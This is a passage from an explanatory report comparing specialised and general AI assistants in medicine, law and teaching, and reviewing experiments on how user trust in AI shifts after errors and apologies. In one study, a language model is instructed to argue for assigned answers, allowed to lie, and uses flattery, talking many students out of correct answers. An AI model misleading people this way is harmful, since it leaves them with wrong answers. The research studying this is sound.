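Another objection was that the researchers typed each question into the clinical tools' websites by hand but queried the general models through developer interfaces, which can have different hidden instructions and length limits. The researchers replied that the clinical companies offered no developer interface. They also declined to standardize the length or format of the answers, because doctors would see the products' own formatting in practice.

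### A second comparison with the opposite result

*Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, three days after the study appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The resulting paper, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and either chose the better one or called them equal. In all, 149 physicians took part.

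The evaluators preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15% and called the other 40% equal. OpenEvidence also won more often than it lost against Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all three opponents, its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers had ties to the company, and they fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which product was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2% completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in such tools. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller but still clear among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, at 23 points compared with 34 among its users.

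Physicians typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, reading two answers and making five judgements. That left little time to look anything up, so the accuracy ratings partly measure how accurate an answer seemed to a specialist. Preferences also don't show error rates, because two answers rated equal may both be right or both be wrong. A doctor therefore can't learn from the study how often she would need to correct either product.

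### A count of severe errors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured errors more directly. They started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variations of them. A panel of 29 physicians rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers then compared each product's recommendations with these ratings. They counted a severe error if following the advice exactly could cause severe harm, including harm from something essential that the advice left out.

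Palmer reports that, in the July 2026 version, four clinical tools that use retrieval made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. The general models' rates ranged from 8.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst clinical tool therefore did better than the best general model, which is the strongest evidence so far that specialised products can make fewer serious errors.

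More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a product that gives fuller recommendations has a large advantage. Adding an example to the prompt to encourage complete answers improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, though the clinical tools still led as a group. Some of the original gap probably arose because the general models lacked clear instructions about how thorough an answer the test required, which a company could fix.

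The clinical tools came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. These companies gave the researchers automated access after the team had published sample cases and its grading rules, so the companies could have adjusted their products for the test. To check for this, the researchers kept other cases private. Scores on the public and private cases were close, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results. A company could still have tuned its product to the style of answer that scored well under the grading rules, since that would raise its scores on both sets.

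### Why the medical studies disagree

Each of the two physician-rated comparisons favoured the kind of product its questions came from. The NYU study used questions that its clinicians had asked a version of GPT, and Feng's used questions from OpenEvidence users. Doctors may learn what each product handles well and choose accordingly. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's queries were short and Feng's were far longer, although the samples Feng and colleagues published include some as short as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

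The method of access probably mattered too. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical tools both by hand and through developer interfaces, and the hand-entered results were worse every time, though the tests ran on slightly different dates and product updates may explain part of the gap. Testing by hand, as NYU did, may therefore have understated what the clinical tools could do, but it was closer to how most doctors use them.

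Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in the same format, which may have removed OpenEvidence's weakness in presentation. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity. If its overall score of 3.24 is a simple average of the four ratings, the other three averaged 3.37, still below the general models' overall scores. Poor presentation can therefore explain some of OpenEvidence's lower score, but probably not all of it.

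The two studies reached opposite results even on HealthBench. In NYU's test, which used models as graders, OpenEvidence scored 14 to 25 points below the general models. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians judged answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy by 14 percentage points. The samples and model versions differed, but the choice of judge probably also contributed. When Feng and colleagues had models judge the same answers the physicians saw, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own.

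The type of task can also change the ranking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested ten systems in Chinese. The two built for medicine, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall. But OpenEvidence came first when systems had to find the problem in a full laboratory report, and seventh when the question stated the problem and supplied the necessary facts. All ten systems answered at least 97% of multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly, so a test of medical knowledge alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

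These results give doctors little reason to use one product for everything. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The Chinese results might suggest using them the other way round, but they depend heavily on Chinese guidelines, which OpenEvidence may not cover well. A hospital could learn more by testing both products on a few hundred of its own doctors' questions.

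### Similar accuracy, better sources in law

In law, the clearest comparison found almost no difference in accuracy. *VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Law firms supplied 200 questions typical of their work, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate.

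The legal products scored an average of six points higher on the quality of their sources. Better sources can be valuable even if the error rate is the same, because they make answers quicker to check. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to verify an answer from ChatGPT and 5 minutes to verify one that cites the right case, she saves 15 minutes each time and is more likely to check at all.

Vals also gave the questions to practising lawyers, who answered without generative AI. They averaged 69% on a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which sometimes lacked points the graders expected, so their lower score doesn't necessarily mean they gave more wrong advice.

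Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing from these results. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores may make legal products look better than they are on average.

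The answers date from July 2025, and both kinds of product have changed since. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that legal research tools hallucinated on at least one query in six, but that result is also largely out of date. A law firm choosing between Westlaw's assistant and ChatGPT today can't rely on either study.

### One model with different documents

The medical and legal studies compare finished products, which differ in many ways at once. O'Dell and DeOrio (2025), in *Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning*, came closer to isolating the effect of a chatbot's sources. They built six GPT-4 chatbots for a web programming course at the University of Michigan. One had documents for all five course projects, and the other five each had documents for a single project. They compared these with ChatGPT, which also ran GPT-4 but had no course documents.

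Instructors put 340 real student questions to the chatbots. For the single-project bots, they chose the one that matched the question.

| Chatbot | Correct | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no course documents | 70% | 26% |
| Documents for all five projects | 80% | 70% |
| Documents for one project | 77% | 70% |

The course documents improved helpfulness a lot and correctness less. One student asked whether the times shown on a web page had to update without reloading. ChatGPT listed the advantages of each approach, which was reasonable advice but didn't answer the question. The course bots replied that updating when the page reloaded was enough. A better general model would have had the same problem as ChatGPT, because the answer depended on what the instructors wanted.

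Narrowing the documents further, from five projects to one, brought no detectable benefit. With 340 questions, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. But an instructor always picked the right single-project bot, whereas students would sometimes have picked the wrong one, so the broader course bot would probably be the better product, as well as easier to maintain.

The test has some weaknesses. The instructors who entered the questions also graded the answers, so they knew which bot had written each one. The course bots had instructions to be brief and to admit when they didn't know, so the documents may not account for the whole improvement. They also had more than 2,500 earlier question threads from the course forum, some of which probably resembled the test questions. A new course wouldn't have these threads. GPT-4 is also several generations old, although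 a newer model would still need to be told the course's rules.

### Which kind of narrowing helps

The Michigan results support narrowing by source when the documents contain information the model couldn't otherwise get, such as a shop's refund policy or a hospital's own procedures. The case is weaker for public medical knowledge, because general models have learned much of it and can search for more. Vishwanath's and Feng's teams both let the general models search the web, so both compared curated sources with open ones, but they got opposite results.

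A model trained for a specific field doesn't reliably do better than a general one. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones on questions about HIV care, although one, MedGemma-27B, often came second. The medical models also differed in age and size, so the comparison doesn't prove that medical training is useless. Such training can make a model lose some of its general abilities, which might cancel part of the gain.

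Some results also favour specialised systems. Baichuan-M4 led the Chinese test overall. In *GastroGPT*, an older system for stomach and bowel medicine scored 8.1 out of 10 for clinical usefulness, against 7.0 for the best of three general models. However, that study used only ten simulated cases, and the general models are now obsolete. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 products on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence, a specialised product, and Microsoft Copilot, a general one, performed best.

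Instructions and interface clearly affect results, as the prompts for complete answers in Wu's study showed. They are also the easiest features of a narrow product for a general assistant to copy. ChatGPT could recognise a doctor's question and give a longer, more structured answer, while still answering other people's questions about recipes.

None of these studies shows that refusing other subjects makes answers within a field more accurate. To test that, researchers would need to give two products the same model, documents and instructions, and let only one accept questions from outside the field. The Michigan comparison of one project with five comes closest to this test, and it showed no benefit. Restricting the field may still prevent errors by keeping out the hardest questions.

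### How retrieval can make an answer worse

Retrieval helps when it gives the model a fact it lacks, but it can also distract a model that would have been right without it. Oermann told Palmer that clinical tools can fetch the wrong references. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time without documents, 3% with the right document and 40% with a misleading one. If the software finds the right document in a share r of cases and a misleading one in the rest, the error rate is

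3% × r + 40% × (1 − r)

This is below 10% only if r is above 81%. If a newer model is wrong just 5% of the time without documents and the other figures stay the same, the software has to find the right document about 95% of the time. For questions about one shop's refund policy, the model might be wrong 30% of the time on its own, and retrieval would then help whenever r was above 27%. The same search software could therefore reduce errors about a shop's policy and increase errors about common medical facts. As models improve, retrieval has to find the right document more often to reduce errors, unless the models also get better at ignoring documents that don't apply.

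A document on the right subject can still be wrong for the case. A guideline on a painkiller, for example, may apply only to adults, use a different unit or come from a country with different rules. For their scoring criteria, Zhao and colleagues had physicians check that each piece of evidence fitted the patient. They recommend testing retrieval systems in the same way, and testing whether the evidence leads to suitable advice. In their laboratory cases, Baichuan-M4 was the best of the ten systems at matching a case to the relevant evidence, but the worst at recommending what to do next. Systems earned part of the matching score by naming a source unprompted, so the score may overstate how well Baichuan-M4 understood the evidence.

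Limiting how many documents the model receives can cause omissions. The Michigan bots gave it at most four per question. That may be enough for a question about one assignment, but a question about the law in all 50 American states could need 50. When Vals AI asked such a question, Alexi relied on a secondary source and gave an incomplete summary, and Counsel Stack ran out of time. On questions involving more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by an average of 14 points, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose score didn't drop.

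A closed collection can also be out of date. ChatGPT's sources were better than the legal products' only on questions that required the latest information, probably because it searched the open web. A legal publisher can reduce this problem by updating its database every day, but the product will still miss rulings issued since the last update.

If a search finds nothing suitable, the product has to decline to answer or rely on what the model learned in training. In eight cases, ChatGPT responded that it couldn't find the right documents. It often answered from its training anyway, and the graders sometimes gave it partial marks. A lawyer may find such an answer useful as a starting point, provided it makes clear which statements have no source.

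## How users' trust changes as they meet errors

A lawyer who uses an AI research assistant every day could learn from its mistakes which answers to check. She would then catch most errors on the subjects where it is weak, so its errors would do less harm. But she has to discover the mistakes and judge correctly from them whether to trust the next answer. Experiments suggest that people only partly manage this, and a broad assistant gives them more chances to draw the wrong conclusion.

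### Learning from an assistant's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people advisers with very different records and measured how often people followed the next piece of advice. In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were tricky, and the students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, answering each one again and then seeing the correct answer on the screen.

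The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for in each conversation and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The fifth conversation, which was the test, concerned a question the student felt unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's original answer. It was right about half the time in every group, so the groups differed only in how often they had already seen it be right.

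For the second experiment, the team repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers.

| Adviser's record before the test | Students who switched to its answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four right out of four | 95% | 90% |
| Two right out of four | 80% | 88% |
| None right out of four | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on an adviser that had misled them, but most of them still followed it. A short calculation gives an idea of how much they should have adjusted. Suppose a student begins with no idea of the adviser's accuracy and considers every level from 0% to 100% equally likely. If it gets *k* of four answers right, the chance that it will be right next time is (*k* + 1)/6, which gives 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 for the three records. The average student was 21% confident in her answer to the test question. If 0% means a pure guess,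 she thought the opposite answer had about a 40% chance of being right before the adviser wrote anything. Combining the two gives

odds that the adviser is right = (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The chance is 77% for the adviser that had always been right, 40% for the one that had been right half the time and 12% for the one that had always been wrong. Based on their records alone, she should have followed only the first.

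The calculation leaves out the adviser's arguments, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. But the arguments were a poor guide to the right answers on the test questions. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 82% of students when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one. The students' accuracy fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

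Participants' ratings of the adviser reflected its accuracy better than their behaviour did. They rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1, yet 61% of those who had the always-wrong adviser followed it.

### When nobody reveals the right answer

Jones and colleagues had expected students to notice clues even without feedback, such as contradictions or weak arguments, but their design left few other clues. Each student was confidently right about two of the first four questions and confidently wrong about the other two, so an always-right adviser and an always-wrong one each agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. Outside the laboratory, people are probably right about more than half of the things they feel sure of, so they would have somewhat better evidence about an assistant that kept contradicting them.

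In the third experiment, the team randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They made persuasion harder by testing each student on the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every change of mind was a mistake. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

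| | Switched to the wrong answer, adviser always right before | Switched to the wrong answer, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser talked 48% of students out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for the always-right one. The difference was well within what chance could produce. The result confirms that students who couldn't check the answers failed to tell the two advisers apart, but it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad adviser.

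Feedback protected students from the bad adviser but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the good one. After four confirmed successes, the good adviser persuaded 67% of students to give up a right answer, compared with 38% when they had no confirmation. Their deference was reasonable, since it usually makes sense to follow an adviser with a perfect record. But a user who has correctly learned to rely on a good assistant will be easier to mislead on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

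Students without feedback did reject some of the adviser's false answers. In the first four conversations, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had rejected its false answers were no warier of it on the test question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Such a user may correct one of an assistant's mistakes and still accept the next.

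### Human advisers and a language model

In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Jones and colleagues didn't tell them which adviser they had, but 94% of those paired with GPT-5 guessed correctly. Across all conversations, 83% of final answers matched the one GPT-5 argued for, compared with 65% for human advisers. When adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

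However, the human advisers weren't experts. They had to defend an assigned answer, which contradicted their own view about half the time, and their messages were typically a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The experiment can't establish that people would trust an assistant over a doctor or a lawyer.

People also gave GPT-5 more credit than human advisers for its successes and penalized it more for its errors. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even after two errors, GPT-5 persuaded about as many people as a human adviser who had made none.

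Trust in GPT-5 seemed to start high and fall with errors rather than build gradually. When GPT-5 had a perfect record, its success rate rose only from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which wasn't a significant change. That comparison probably understates the benefit of a good record, because most of the first conversations involved a true answer and only half of the last ones did. Among conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, the rate rose from 74% to 90%.

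Across the first three experiments, students who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who liked effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Of the tactics the language models used, flattery in the opening message was most clearly associated with successful persuasion, but the team couldn't establish that it caused the success.

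### How quickly users could learn in practice

These experiments differ from ordinary use. The participants had five short conversations in one session, earned nothing for being right and answered questions that the team had chosen to be hard. The team had instructed the model to persuade, so it defended wrong answers more persistently than an ordinary assistant, which may correct a mistake when the user objects. On the other hand, the participants always had their own answer to compare with the adviser's, while many people turn to an assistant because they have none.

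Real assistants are also wrong much less often than the bad advisers in these experiments, so users have fewer errors to learn from. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a user learns whether each answer was right, she needs 59 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If she learns this for only one answer in ten, she needs about 590 answers, which takes about two months at ten questions a day.

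Partial feedback can also mislead a user. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, but she discovers only one in five of those errors and counts all the other answers as right. She will estimate the error rate at 1%. More experience won't correct the estimate, because she will keep counting the errors she misses as correct answers.

### Severe errors and late ones

People also give some mistakes more weight than others. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images each, labeled by a simulated classifier. The participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful posts. The classifier flagged one harmless image as dangerous for most participants and made no mistakes for the rest. The mistake was either serious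 or minor, and came first, last or at a random point.

Trust averaged 2.72 on a five-point scale when a serious mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did, although the classifier got 13 of 14 images right in both cases. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting. Excluding participants who saw no mistakes weakened the evidence that a serious error does extra damage to trust when it comes last (p = 0.08).

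It makes sense to react more strongly to a serious error, because it may show the user that errors can do more damage than she thought, even if they are no more common. The effect of timing is harder to justify, since the order of the images is not evidence of the classifier's accuracy. The effect may also be short-lived, because Freel and colleagues asked about trust immediately after the last image. In one earlier robot study they cite, late failures damaged trust the most, while in another, severe early failures did.

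The experiment used an image classifier and measured only what people said about it, so it is indirect evidence about reliance on a chatbot. Still, Freel and colleagues point out that a company could abuse the effect by ending each session with an easy task, which could improve trust ratings without preventing any errors.

### Errors made with confidence

Users learn more from a mistake if the system had claimed to be sure. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated system's answer and stated confidence. The questions had invented premises, so participants couldn't know the answers. They judged whether the system's answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they had won.

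In the control group, the system's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy throughout. Another group saw ten questions on which this was true, then five on which the system was confidently wrong, then 45 more on which its confidence was a good guide again. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged the system's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. A third group saw five answers that were right but came with low confidence, which also reduced bets, though by less.

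The loss of trust cost people money. From the 19th question on, people in the control group won an average of 207 cents, while those who had seen five confident errors won 158 and those who had seen nine won 118. Those who had seen a single error won 188, but the drop in their bets was too small to rule out chance.

Participants could not know that the fault was temporary, so some caution was sensible. But 25 questions later they were still betting less than the control group, although the stated confidence had become useful again. Users may therefore rely too little on a product for some time after a company fixes a fault. The bets are an imperfect measure of trust, because participants could also bet that the system was wrong, so a low bet meant that they were unsure whether it was right.

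### Why other studies found people abandoning algorithms

Older research suggests that people judge machines too harshly. In five experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues had participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, a human, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst's team called this algorithm aversion. Jones and colleagues note that later work found the opposite, known as algorithm appreciation, in other circumstances.

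Feedback explains part of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants relied less on the forecasts after seeing how far off they were, and Jones's participants relied less on the adviser after learning that it had been wrong. The fourth experiment also found a mild version of Dietvorst's result: two errors reduced reliance on GPT-5 much more than reliance on a human adviser. The studies that find people trusting machines too much tend to be those in which participants don't see the errors.

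The studies also differed in the alternatives people had. Dietvorst's participants could switch to a human forecaster, whereas students in Jones's first experiment could only fall back on answers they thought little better than guesses. When students were sure of their own answers, in the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser's success rate with feedback fell from 61% to 21%. A user with a trusted reference book may likewise drop an assistant after one bad error, while someone with no other source may keep using it.

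Unlike a numerical forecast, a language model's answer can also come with supporting arguments. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21% of students in conversation but only 6% with a one-line hint. Results from older systems that gave only recommendations may therefore overstate how quickly people will give up on a chatbot.

### From familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones

A user of a general-purpose assistant may discover its mistakes in one field and depend on it in another. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) recreated this situation with 300 people. Half of them saw a simulated AI name animals, alternating between common ones such as cats and obscure ones such as the markhor, a wild goat. The other half saw it name ordinary shapes mixed with shapes the researchers had invented. Nobody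 got feedback, but some errors were easy to spot without it, such as when the AI called a rectangle a circle.

Participants used the AI's performance on easy items to judge its answers on hard ones. If the AI had just named a familiar shape correctly, the odds that they would accept its label for the next unfamiliar shape were 1.62 times as high as after a mistake. At that ratio, someone who would accept half of the unfamiliar labels after a mistake would accept 62% after a correct answer. The ratio for animals was 1.56.

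The AI's accuracy was 80% for the first ten items, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.94 after the first ten items to 3.20 after the second ten in the shape task, and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. When accuracy returned to 80%, trust recovered only partly in the group that saw no message about the errors. Apologies and other messages meant to repair trust changed how much it recovered. People who trusted the AI more at the start also tended to trust it more at the end, after seeing the same errors.

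Unlike Jones's participants, these participants became warier without feedback, probably because they could be certain when the AI was wrong. They judged the familiar shapes correctly more than 99% of the time, and the AI gave only a label, with no argument for it. Jones's participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so they could learn little about the adviser from a disagreement. A user's own knowledge can replace feedback, but only if she really has it and the assistant doesn't talk her out of it.

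Distrust spreads in the same way from one type of question to another. In another version of the betting game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with maths questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents, so more than half of the loss carried over to questions without the fault. Participants did distinguish between the two types, but each question was labelled with its type. Someone asking an assistant about a tenancy dispute has no such label to help them judge whether its record on tax law is relevant.

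### Why a better model can mislead more

Judging a model's ability at one task by its performance on another works well only if the two abilities are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example of two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. After some practice, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it is always right. She sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus and trusts it with all three subjects. If she asks equally often about each, the second model is wrong a third of the time, although it can do everything the first can and more.

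Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task to study how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged. A program trained on the data predicted a revision in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People therefore seem to draw broader conclusions from failures than from successes.

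The team then compared these expectations with what eight models could do. The score for each pair of questions was

*y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model got the second question right and 0 if it didn't, and *b* is the person's belief that it would. A larger α puts more weight on anticipating the model's failures. With α at 1, which suits someone who will use a model that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57 after rescaling. With α at 99, for someone who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest. People had expected it to succeed on too many of the questions it got wrong.

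The gap at that strict setting was tiny, and all eight models were between 0.379 and 0.392. The beliefs in this comparison also came from the trained program, and each was based on a single example of a model's work. The models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. The problem behind it would disappear only if models came to fail where people expect them to.

The cost of a wrong inference depends on whether it leads the user to trust the assistant too much or too little. In the earlier example, a broad assistant is wrong 2% of the time in area A and 25% of the time in area B. Suppose a mistake in either area costs $100 and a check costs $4. A user who knows A well sees the assistant's good record there and assumes it is as reliable in B. She expects to lose only $2 per question by not checking, so she skips the check. Her expected loss is actually $25, which is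 $21 more than the cost of checking. A user who knows B well assumes the assistant is as unreliable in A and checks every answer there. She pays $4 to avoid an expected loss of $2, so her wrong inference costs her only $2 per question.

A product confined to A would prevent both mistakes, which counts in favour of narrow products even if they are no more accurate. But a narrow product can still be more reliable on some questions in its field than on others. The legal products in Vals AI's test, for example, did worse on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, so a lawyer who had tried one only on questions about her own state would have expected too much of it. Narrowing a product helps most when the tasks it still accepts are all about equally difficult for it.

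### Evidence from everyday use

Anthropic's 2026 research on Claude Code, its coding agent, is one of the few studies that follow people's reliance on assistants over months. By default, the agent asked permission before each action, but users could approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the research. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

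A plausible reading is that experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. That would fit well-informed trust, which programmers are well placed to develop because they learn quickly when code doesn't run. People asking for medical or career advice may wait years for feedback or never get it, so they might not show the same pattern.

The figures could also have less encouraging explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, on which any agent needs more correction, and cautious users may leave. For example, if 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 50 of the other 80 give up on the product, the share of users who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40%, although none of the remaining users has changed their behaviour.

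Users who approve each step may not be checking carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But if three prompts in 100 are dangerous, a user who rejects exactly those three has the same approval rate as one who rejects three at random. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would need to know which actions they should have refused.

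People who use assistants regularly worry about errors. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes interviews that a version of Claude conducted in December 2025 with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that about 27% named AI errors as a concern, more than named any other. Job losses and the loss of human autonomy came next, at 22%.

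Nearly three-quarters of participants described their concerns without mentioning unreliability, though they could name several and averaged 2.3 each, according to AI Native Landscape's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*. The survey missed anyone who had already given up on Claude because of its mistakes, and it can't show whether participants who worried about errors checked more answers than those who didn't. One participant called the hallucinations "a disaster" and described losing many hours of work, so at least some of the concern came from errors that people discovered too late.

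## Do apologies and explanations restore trust?

Someone who has lost hours of work to a hallucination may give up on the assistant, or keep using it but check every answer. The company would usually prefer that they use it as they did before. It can try to fix the fault, but changing the message the assistant shows after a mistake is much easier. Researchers have tested several such messages, many of which come from studies of how people regain each other's trust.

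### What each message is for

Suppose an assistant told a customer that she had 30 days to return a coat, and the shop turned her away because the limit was 14. The company could respond in several ways:

| Strategy | Example | Intended effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong deadline." | She thinks better of the assistant |
| Explanation | "I used the rule for online orders, but you bought the coat in the shop." | She understands what went wrong |
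| Denial | "The shop's website was out of date." | She blames something else |
| Promise | "I'll check the shop's own terms next time." | She expects better answers |
| Model update | "A new version now answers your questions." | She believes the company has dealt with the cause |
| Showing confidence | "14 days (60% sure)" | She doubts the weaker answers instead of all of them |
| User control | A button for correcting the answer | She feels able to limit the damage |

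*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. One experiment may therefore include an explanation in its apology while another tests explanations separately, which makes their results hard to compare.

The customer also learns more from some of these messages than from others. An apology alone doesn't show her how often the assistant makes mistakes. If she learns from an explanation that the assistant confused online and in-store purchases, she knows which of its other answers to check. But a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation can be false too. A promise not to repeat the mistake may not hold either, because a model doesn't normally learn from a conversation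 once it ends. Unless the product saves a note or the company changes something, the next customer may get the same wrong deadline.

In *Who’s Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared routine, empathetic and explanatory chatbot apologies. They generally preferred the explanatory ones, although this depended on the context. This preference could mislead them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

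### One wrong answer in twenty

In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested how trust recovers after a single error. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. Only the third answer was wrong. Each participant saw one of three strategies: confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. After every answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

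Trust fell immediately after the error and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, with no difference between the strategies. A logarithmic curve has the form

trust = a + b × ln(n)

where n is the number of answers since the error, and a and b are constants. Trust rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because each doubling of n adds the same amount. Suppose a user's trust is 6 out of 7 before an error and 3 just after it. If the first correct answer raises it to 3.5 and each doubling adds half a point, it will reach 4 after two correct answers, 4.5 after four and 5.5 after sixteen. She would need 32 correct answers to get back to 6, but participants in this experiment saw only 17 answers after the error.

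Even without the three strategies, later correct answers could have produced a recovery in trust that slowed over time. Suppose a user starts with no idea of the model's accuracy and judges it only by counting right and wrong answers, as in the earlier calculation for advisers. After two right answers, she puts the chance that the next will be right at 75%. The error lowers this to 60%. The next three correct answers raise it to 67%, 71% and 75%, with each adding less than the one before.

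The study can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of the correct answers, because every participant received both. No group saw the error without also receiving a repair strategy, so equal recovery could mean that all three strategies worked equally well or that none had any effect. Each strategy had only about 23 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between strategies. Participants who rated the answers as more reliable also trusted the model more, which suggests that the answers mattered.

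Trust recovered much more slowly than perceived reliability, and some participants described lasting distrust. That is partly reasonable, since a person can be sure that one trivia answer is right without being sure the next one will be. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors may damage trust permanently, but an experiment with 20 questions is too short to show how long the damage lasts.

### Comparisons with no repair

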